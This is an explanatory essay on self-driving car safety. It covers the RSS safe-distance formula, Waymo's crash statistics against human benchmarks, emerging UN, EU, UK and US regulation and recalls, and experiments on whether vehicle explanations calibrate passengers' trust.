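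In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving technology supplier, propose a less strict approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They note that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in by traffic can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' *reasonable* mistakes. It turns the legal idea of a duty of care into formulas that engineers can check.

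The best known of these gives the smallest safe gap to the car ahead:

*d* = *v*·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v* + *a*·*ρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*c*)

Here *v* is the vehicle's own speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The vehicle takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than *c*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

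Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the response takes 0.5 s, the vehicle could accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s². The calculation has four steps:

1. Before it responds, the vehicle covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 7.9 m and reaches 16.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 16.5² / (2 × 4) = 34.0 m to stop.
3. The car ahead needs 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 m to stop.
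4. The safe gap is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 m.

If the vehicle can count on braking at 8 m/s² itself, step 2 gives 17.0 m and the gap shrinks to 10.8 m.

The planner sets the gap to the car ahead without relying on a prediction of whether that car will brake. If a predictor put the chance of hard braking at 0.0005 when it was really 0.03, the vehicle would keep the same gap as it would with the correct estimate.

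### The assumptions behind the bound

The formula replaces the forecast with assumptions about braking, which can also be wrong. Suppose the vehicle keeps a gap of 10.8 m on the assumption that it can brake at 8 m/s², but worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the vehicle will hit it at a relative speed of about 37 km/h. The assumed braking of the car ahead matters less but is also uncertain. Some cars can brake at about 10 m/s² on a dry road, which would raise the 27.8 m gap to 30.7 m.

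These assumptions are still easier to justify than a forecast. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake on wet and dry roads, and physics sets a maximum, but there is no comparable limit on how often a driver decides to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values for the industry and regulators to agree on.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel if its assumptions hold. The proof also applies to code generated from the model. It does not cover sideways movements such as a cut-in, and it can't show that a real car's tyres will brake as hard as the model assumes.

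Cautious assumptions also lengthen the gaps between cars, so a lane carries fewer of them. If every car were 4.5 m long and travelled at 15 m/s, a lane could carry about 1,700 cars an hour with 27.8 m gaps and about 3,500 with 10.8 m gaps. Other drivers may also cut into the longer gap, which forces the automated vehicle to drop back again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic, and they designed RSS partly to avoid this.

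At a side road, the choice of assumption matters even more. If the vehicle assumes that every waiting car may pull out, it will slow down at each one. If it assumes that waiting cars always give way, it will sometimes be wrong, as Cruise's software was when it expected a speeding car to turn right from a turn lane. RSS allows for reasonable mistakes by others, but someone has to decide which mistakes are reasonable. That depends on how often people make them, so engineers still need evidence about rare behaviour.

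A sensible compromise is to use learned forecasts to choose a smooth, efficient path from among those that pass a worst-case check. The check could include a rule that the vehicle may not steer into a space based on a prediction that another car will leave it. Such a rule would probably have stopped the Zoox robotaxi from steering right in Las Vegas, however confident its forecast was.

### Evidence from the whole vehicle

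A company could also count how often its vehicles crash instead of checking whether each forecast is right. But serious crashes are rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

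Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much harder target because they expect the public to demand that machines be a thousand times safer than people. They say that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the count would have to restart after any change to the planning software.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. That is nearly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their calculation requires that no deaths occur over those miles. Waymo writes that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Less severe crashes are more common, so they allow firmer conclusions.

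*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, and covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, reached similar conclusions with a different method. For the preprint *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the report of every crash from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

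| Study | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% (87% to 99%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Airbag, between vehicles at intersections | 91% (76% to 98%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | All police-reportable | 68% (60% to 75%) |
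| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Driving into the vehicle ahead | 91% (63% to 98%) |

Kusano and colleagues also found that Waymo had significantly fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes overall, and did not do significantly worse in any crash type. The two studies cover mostly the same driving, so their agreement is a check on the methods but adds little independent evidence.

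Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of the latest cars. The advantage therefore isn't merely due to Waymo's vehicles being newer.

The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark, which is uncertain. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers on either benchmark, with a reduction of 90% on Waymo's and about 76%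 on Teoh and colleagues'.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars can't explain the whole result, because airbag crashes fell by a similar amount. Teoh and colleagues also caution that performing better than the average human driver does not make a car safe, since that average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

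The 50 million miles provide almost no evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

### Does a good record make evidence about the predictor unnecessary?

A low crash rate is better evidence of safety than any prediction score because it measures harm directly. It also reflects the planner, the brakes and other drivers' reactions, which prediction benchmarks leave out. If a vehicle rarely crashes, its passengers have little reason to care how well it predicts motion.

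But the rate doesn't show how much the predictor contributed. Most of the drop in intersection crashes could come from good forecasts, or from the car never running a red light and having no drunk driver. The rate is also an average over all situations, so a serious fault may barely change it. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Suppose one prediction fault causes an injury crash every 20 million miles (an invented number). Removing it would lower Waymo's rate to 0.62 and change the reduction relative to the benchmark from 82% to 84%. That difference would be hard to notice, though the fault would have caused about 13 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage.

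For some road users, there are too few crashes to estimate even an average rate reliably. Teoh and colleagues counted three police-reportable crashes with cyclists. Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been much lower or much higher than the human one. Waymo's newer figures, based on over five times the distance, show 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes.

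A fleet record also comes too late to protect the first people who share the road with a vehicle. Tests before release can at least expose a weak system quickly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Detecting a crash rate that high does not take millions of miles of driving, which are necessary only when a system is already good.

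New software is a harder problem, because most of the record comes from versions that the company has since replaced. Engineers can often show that a change affects little, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go too far when they say that changing one line invalidates all earlier evidence. But a routine update can introduce a serious fault, as Cruise's did before the bus crash.

Waymo pools its software releases in these statistics and judges each new release by a separate safety framework and safety case. It argues that the good record builds confidence in this process, and so in later releases that pass it. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for a release that changes the predictor's design, and Waymo's recalls show that the process sometimes misses faults.

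The argument for new cities is similar. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes in all five of its areas, with reductions ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so its performance has carried over to new areas several times. But none of these places gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations.

The results also do not apply to other companies. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. This method can show that one type of crash makes up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not whether the company crashes often.

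Fleets can also collect evidence about the predictor itself, much faster than evidence about crashes. In the invented safety case, there are 300 missed warnings for every collision, so a company that counts missed warnings will notice the predictor getting worse long before the crash rate changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues fairly object that near misses of this kind may not be a reliable guide to accidents in rare, difficult cases. For example, the emergency brake might prevent a collision after 299 out of 300 ordinary missed warnings but still fail every time a van blocks the view.

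## What do regulators require before and after a vehicle is on the road?

A company's safety case and crash record protect the public better when someone outside the company can demand them and act on them. Regulators can decide what a maker must show before its vehicle goes on the road, and can require repairs or restrict where the vehicle drives afterwards. The main regimes cover the motion predictor only indirectly, through requirements for the vehicle's behaviour and the maker's procedures, and none sets a standard for the predictor's accuracy or calibration.

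### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It voted on two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

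Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027. The other version has no such date because each country decides how much of it to put into national law.

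Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the main driving requirements from the draft of January 2026. The system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". The system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, and must aim to make any collision it can't avoid less severe. The draft sets no numerical limits and doesn't require any particular technology.

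None of these sentences mentions prediction, though a vehicle could hardly comply without it. Because the first requirement uses the word "cause", a predictor could satisfy it while badly underestimating how often drivers waiting at the side road pull out illegally. If the automated vehicle hit such a car, many people would say the other driver caused the collision.

The rules also require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", which is a stricter test. Such a driver slows down when a car starts to creep out of a side road, whoever has priority. The manufacturer has to explain how it applies this benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a summary of a British proposal, the manufacturer could use a "reference driver" or a "behaviour-based" approach. Presumably the first compares the system with a model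 of a good driver in the same situation, and the second checks for particular behaviours, such as leaving room for a car that may pull out. A predictor's weakness at side roads might show up under only one of these approaches.

The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor its vehicles after release. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. An authority can question the evidence and ask for more tests, so it could ask how often the predictor fails to predict a car pulling out. But it doesn't have to, and two authorities may well ask different questions. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies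 requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provisions.

The vehicle must also record what Sidley describes as "safety-related ADS performance data", which investigators can retrieve in a standard format, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret it. This data may not include the vehicle's predictions. The investigators in Tempe could trace the fault because Uber had stored each label and predicted path. A record of speed, braking and whether the system was switched on would have shown that the car braked too late, but not that its software had predicted that the woman would stay where she was.

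### What the EU approves

The EU has its own approval rules for driverless vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A manufacturer must show that its system is free of unreasonable risk, defined as a higher "overall level of risk" than manual driving in comparable services and situations. This is an average, and like the averages in the evidence on prediction, it can hide poor performance in particular situations. For example, a driverless shuttle might have 80% fewer injuries than human drivers in general but twice as many injuries to cyclists at roundabouts (invented numbers). Its overall risk could be much lower than a human driver's even though its predictor is dangerous to cyclists.

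The regulation's definition of "operational safety" applies more directly to the predictor. The term means the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in a system that has no fault, or from foreseeable errors by other road users. The regulation gives "false/missed detection" as an example of such a weakness, and a false forecast fits equally well. In the list of driving tasks, preparing a response comes directly after detecting, recognising and classifying objects, so forecasting is presumably part of the preparation.

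Manufacturers must give the authority an outline of the software architecture and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", and describe how they chose the ordinary, critical and failure scenarios for their tests. An authority investigating a predictor could start from these documents, but it would learn very little from a block diagram that shows prediction only as a labelled box. After approval, manufacturers report data on how the system performs in use.

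The most explicit provision on anticipation applies only to car parks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 rules in March 2026 to let manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. A vehicle that parks itself must keep a safe distance from other road users and "adapt its speed in an anticipatory manner". It must avoid all collisions with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path.

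Such an absolute requirement is more realistic in a car park, where the speed limit for these systems is 30 km/h. A car braking at 8 m/s² from that speed stops in about 4 m, not counting reaction time. In one test, a moving object crosses the vehicle's path, sometimes from behind an obstruction. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing. A vehicle could pass because it predicts that someone may step out from behind a parked van, or because it drives slowly past everything. Either approach can protect the pedestrian, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

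The EU will probably add the UN regulation to its approval system. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the June vote, predicted that this would happen shortly after the vote.

### Does the EU AI Act require interpretable predictions?

Researchers often justify work on interpretable prediction by citing the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Other articles cover risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These rules may seem to clearly apply to motion predictors, because their errors can kill people.

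But Article 2 exempts AI in vehicles from nearly all of the Act, including Article 13. The Act's first annex lists existing EU product safety laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products covered by section A, such as lifts and toys. The vehicle approval laws are in section B, along with those for aircraft, ships and trains, and the exemption applies to AI in all of these products.

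The AI Act's high-risk requirements are supposed to reach vehicles indirectly. Article 109 amends the EU's vehicle safety regulation so that, when the Commission writes detailed rules for automated vehicles, it must take those requirements "into account" for AI systems that are safety components. The 2022 approval rules are detailed rules of this kind, so future versions could include duties on training data or transparency. However, "take into account" is much weaker than "comply with", and the obligation binds the Commission rather than the manufacturer. The March 2026 amendment came before this obligation began to apply, and its recitals don't mention AI.

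The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's November 2025 proposal was mainly meant to simplify and postpone the high-risk duties, and it left vehicles in section B. It therefore does not support the claim that Article 13 requires car makers to build interpretable predictors.

Even if Article 13 did apply directly, it might not require much. The deployer, usually the company that runs the vehicles rather than the passenger, could arguably "interpret" a readable forecast without knowing how the network works internally. The Act is therefore a weak reason to study the network's internal workings, though there are good engineering reasons to do so.

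### Britain, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of the detail to later rules, but it requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make roads safer. A vehicle must also be able to drive itself legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences.

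The Act sets no requirements for predictors, but it makes the company behind the driving system answerable for how the vehicle drives. It also makes it a crime to give false safety information or to withhold safety information. A company that knew its predictor did badly with cyclists and left this out of its application could be prosecuted. That risk may give companies a stronger reason to test their predictors thoroughly than a general duty of transparency would.

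The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective, as Sidley explains. Such a standard works for brakes, because an inspector can measure stopping distance, but it is much harder to write one for how well a vehicle anticipates other drivers. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, even though the US supported it.

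NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft regulation in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), partly to inform any future US rules. It is also updating its voluntary guidance for manufacturers. The proposed chapters, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include safety cases, work zones, behavioural competencies and data recording, but none is specifically about AI or prediction. Comments are open until July 2027. In February 2026 a congressman introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

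At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation that is based on the UN draft but has "additional and more detailed provisions". China's mandatory standard for recording data in automated vehicles, GB 44497-2024, took effect at the start of 2026.

### When a recall doesn't work

Because the US checks so little before release, it relies heavily on defect reporting and recalls afterwards. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it for free. NHTSA can also start its own investigation, order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, and open a "recall query" to check whether a remedy worked. It needs evidence of a safety defect for all of this, but it doesn't need to know which part of the software failed.

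The longest test of these powers on a driverless fleet concerns school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights or extends its stop arm, since children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped buses. It described a defect in which a car might slow down or stop at first, then drive past while the signals were still on.

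Much of the public evidence came from schools, which is unusual in a field where manufacturers hold most of the data. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

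Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. It said it had already finished installing the new software in mid-November and that the cars would now slow down and stay stopped. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because the violations had continued. Most of the known incidents occurred after Waymo reported that the remedy was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

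The later incidents show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations. Waymo's cars may have met many more buses in the year or so after the update than before it. Suppose the fleet committed 10 violations in 5,000 encounters before the update and 20 in 40,000 afterwards (invented numbers). Two thirds of the violations would have come after the update, even though the rate had fallen from one in 500 to one in 2,000. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs the number of encounters as well as the number of violations, and Waymo is probably the only party that can supply the number of encounters.

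A lower violation rate might still be unacceptable. Traffic law sets a simple rule for school buses because drivers can't reliably predict when a child will run out. The rule makes a forecast unnecessary, since the car must stay stopped even if the predictor puts the chance of a child crossing at 0.0005. A car that stops and then leaves too early doesn't provide the protection the rule was meant to ensure, whatever the cause. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has attributed the violations to prediction.

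NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

### California's freeway restriction

A state that issues permits can act faster than a federal recall inquiry. On 11 November 2026, two days after NHTSA opened its query, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers the company's driverless permits for commercial service and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

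*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and two recent incidents. In one, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break (slowing all the traffic behind them). Another driver's video of the attempt spread on social media.

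Waymo stressed that there was no collision at the construction site and nobody was hurt, but the DMV gave more weight to "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo had already recalled software over freeway construction zones earlier in the year. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026.

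Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, although California's order has no force there. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that California's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems. There is no published test for deciding when they have been corrected. After two failed attempts to fix them, a statement that the new software works would be weak evidence. A count of construction zones that the cars had handled correctly under supervision would be much better.

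Handling a closed lane depends mainly on perception and maps, so the construction incidents provide little evidence about Waymo's predictor. Prediction may have played a role in the traffic break incident. An officer running a traffic break typically weaves across the lanes, and a model that treats the patrol car as ordinary traffic could forecast that it will move aside and leave a gap. Neither the DMV nor Waymo has given this explanation, so it is only a possibility.

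Both regulators acted against a company whose published crash rates are far below those of human drivers. They didn't dispute those rates, but acted because the cars kept making the same mistake in particular situations. This makes sense because crash statistics would take a long time to reveal a danger that arises only at school buses or in construction zones. But it also means that regulators mostly learn about such faults when somebody sees them. A faulty prediction is harder to notice than a car driving past a school bus. If a predictor gives a 0.0005 chance to something that happens 3% of the time, there is no record of the error unless the vehicle logs its forecasts.

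### Should regulators examine the AI itself?

Some officials and researchers think rules on behaviour are not enough for learned systems. Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles. They argued that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions, while approval authorities lacked a "frame of reference" for auditing how that AI was developed (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*). The UN forum set up the group in March 2025. A year later, Sweden's representative repeated that authorities need to know how to assess AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group*, 2026).

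The AI informal group's task is to write a non-binding reference document with guiding questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) lists the document as unfinished in June 2026, with a request to extend the deadline to June 2027. The EU has insisted that this work should not rule out binding requirements later.

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, have made the most detailed case for examining AI components. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues call for new ways of testing these systems, including protocols for testing the robustness of models that predict what other road users will do. They argue that a vehicle can pass a fixed set of track tests and still contain a model that fails when the scene changes slightly. The deletion tests on research predictors support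 this argument.

Japan raised related concerns about end-to-end systems in October 2026. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited insight into decisions, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes identifying the issues before considering whether such systems need their own requirements.

Others prefer rules that don't depend on how a vehicle works. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, welcomed the UN regulation's "technology neutral" approach in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The UN group that will revise the regulation must keep its proposals performance-based and technology-neutral.

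There are good arguments for this position. A rule that required calibrated mode probabilities would make no sense for a network that produces no modes. It could also reward predictors that don't improve driving, because in the closed-loop tests a more accurate predictor didn't always make the vehicle drive better. A predictor is also hard to assess separately from the rest of the driving system. A British paper on whether authorities could approve a complete driving system separately from the vehicle already anticipates problems with dividing up the requirements, suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility. These problems would be worse for a predictor, which is only one part of that system.

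The main weakness of rules on outcomes is that serious outcomes are rare and come too late to prevent harm. Regulators could partly solve this by counting near misses. A European Commission paper tested near-miss indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832. High scores are to be expected, since two vehicles are bound to be close together just before one hits the other. But regulators can calculate both measures without access to the predictor.

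As a compromise, the Netherlands has suggested that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI that covers their data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would not need special tests for each AI product or a new approval for every model update. This would help with a fault like the one Cruise introduced in a routine release, if the auditors checked how the company tests its updates. However, an audit of procedures can't show that a particular predictor is good, and a company that follows a sensible procedure can still miss a rare hazard.

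Requiring vehicles to store their forecasts would be more useful than most of these proposals and should be acceptable to both sides. Investigators could see what a vehicle had predicted before a crash, and authorities could compare thousands of predicted probabilities with what road users did. Manufacturers could still choose how to build their predictors. End-to-end systems that make no explicit forecast would need to store something else, a problem similar to the one Japan has raised. The UN group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments, so binding international rules on any of this are probably years away.

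## Do explanations lead people to trust automated vehicles the right amount?

Engineers and regulators can ask for test results and stored forecasts, but a driver or passenger usually has only the ride and what the car tells them. Researchers have therefore tried adding spoken or written explanations, such as "Slowing down, pedestrian ahead". *What's Happening* (2025) surveyed 30 people, and 27 expected to trust an automated vehicle more if it could explain its actions. They may well be right, but more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the vehicle too little before.

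### What would count as evidence

To find out whether explanations improve calibration, researchers have to vary two things: whether the vehicle explains itself and how reliable it is. They can then check whether explanations widen or narrow the difference in trust between a reliable car and an unreliable one. Suppose an experiment produces these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 (invented numbers):

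| | Reliable car | Unreliable car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| With explanations | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.2 |

Explanations made trust less well calibrated, because they raised it by 1.3 points for the unreliable car and by only 0.5 for the reliable one. Reporting only average trust, which rose from 4.5 to 5.4, would make the explanations look successful. If drivers stop watching the road once their trust exceeds 4.5, they would stop only in the reliable car without explanations, but in both cars with them.

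Many experiments vary only the explanation, comparing trust with and without it. This comparison can't show whether a rise in trust was appropriate, so *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) excludes such studies from its review of research on all kinds of automation, from baggage screening to driving. To qualify, a study had to measure trust, establish how capable the system was, and compare the two. Only 96 of over 1,000 papers did.

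Driving researchers could copy the design of *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an experiment in which lay people judged 15 AI classifications of skin lesions. The researchers varied what they told participants about the system's limitations, and they varied how well the system performed on the cases each participant saw. Participants earned a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the outputs, so they gained nothing by reporting high or low trust. A driving study could ask passengers how many of the next 100 side roads the car will handle safely, and compare their answers with the true rate in the simulator.

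### Questionnaires and behaviour

Most experiments measure trust with a questionnaire, which typically asks people to rate the vehicle from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence, predictability and dependability. Researchers can repeat it several times during a drive to track trust, which changes quickly at first. However, a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate, so nobody can tell from one rating whether trust is too high.

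*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) concludes that methods for measuring trust often lack objectivity, reliability and validity. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which tested questionnaires for trust in AI, recommends measuring trust and distrust separately. A single score could hide, for example, that a passenger admires how a car drives on the motorway but is wary of it at junctions.

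Researchers can also record what drivers do, such as whether they take over, how quickly, and how often they look at the road. These records measure actual reliance, but the reasons for it may be unclear. A driver who takes over when a Level 3 car issues a takeover request may trust the request or distrust the car's driving.

Researchers can judge calibration better from interventions if they know which ones were necessary. Suppose a simulated car handles 90 junctions safely and fails at 10 (invented numbers). Without explanations, drivers intervene at 8 of the failures and at 20 of the safe junctions. With explanations, they intervene at 5 failures and 5 safe junctions. The drop from 28 interventions to 10 suggests that drivers trust the car more, but they now miss five failures instead of two. If a missed failure is a thousand times as harmful as a needless intervention, the total harm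 rises from the equivalent of 2,020 needless interventions to 5,005.

### Explanations that raised trust

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12 km course in a simulator. The car braked by itself for sudden hazards, such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. The fourth group heard nothing.

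Students who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. Their ratings totaled 24.3 on average, apparently out of 40, compared with 21.4 for the other students. Those who heard both messages strayed over the edge of the road least often, 1.1 times on average, but also reported the most negative feelings. Those who heard only "Car is braking" strayed most often, 2.8 times on average. Koo and colleagues suspect that this message made drivers passive, as if the car had taken full control.

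The messages had a significant effect on only one of six driving measures, road-edge excursions. Even if the messages had made no difference, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 26% of the time, so the effect on driving is less certain than it appears.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested when an automated vehicle should explain its actions. Its 32 participants each took four drives of 6 to 8 minutes in a simulated Level 4 vehicle. On one drive, the vehicle explained nothing. On another, it explained each unexpected action 7 seconds beforehand, and on another, within a second afterwards. On the remaining drive, it announced a plan and asked for permission.

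Trust ratings were significantly higher when the explanation came before the vehicle acted than on each of the other three drives. But average trust across the "before" and "after" drives was not significantly different from trust on the drive without explanations. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, concluded in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that "explanations in and of themselves aren't necessarily good things".

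The result also depended on how the researchers measured trust. Participants rated the drive in which the car asked for permission lower than the one with advance explanations, but they placed the two about equally high when ranking all four drives. Different events also happened on each drive. For instance, a vehicle swerved ahead of the car on the silent drive, while the car rerouted around heavy traffic on the drive with advance explanations. Some of the difference in trust may come from these events rather than the explanations.

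Other work also favours explaining before the car acts. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Koo's group, in which advance explanations reduced anxiety, and a 2017 study by Forster and colleagues, in which people trusted a car more when it announced its actions aloud. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from Queensland University of Technology, recommends giving reasons in advance.

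In the experiments by Koo and Du, the automation always acted sensibly, so the extra trust was probably appropriate. But the same well-timed explanation might have raised trust just as much in a car that braked for no reason. The experiments can't rule this out because neither included such a car.

### More understanding without more trust

Du and colleagues contrast their result with a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which the explanation came after the car had asked the driver to take over. Forty people each experienced three takeovers in a simulator, and half were told the reasons for them. Those who were told felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the takeovers, but the explanations had no overall effect on trust or acceptance. After a takeover at roadworks, trust fell in the group that received explanations and stayed the same in the other group.

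This fall in trust may be good for calibration, though it would disappoint a designer who wanted to raise trust. A driver who learns that the car can't manage roadworks has good reason to trust it less there. To confirm that calibration improved, the researchers would have had to check whether trust fell only for situations the car handled badly.

The participants also reported only how well they felt they understood, and this feeling can be wrong, as with the experts who rated displays of forecasts. A stricter test would be to ask drivers to predict which of several new situations will make the car hand back control.

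### Did trust follow reliability?

Kraus and colleagues ran two simulator experiments in 2019 in which the car sometimes malfunctioned. In the first, 31 people played a game on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. For about half, the car suddenly signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. In the second, about half of the 47 people learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could disrupt the sensors, and experienced a malfunction during practice. About half of each group then had a malfunction on the main drive.

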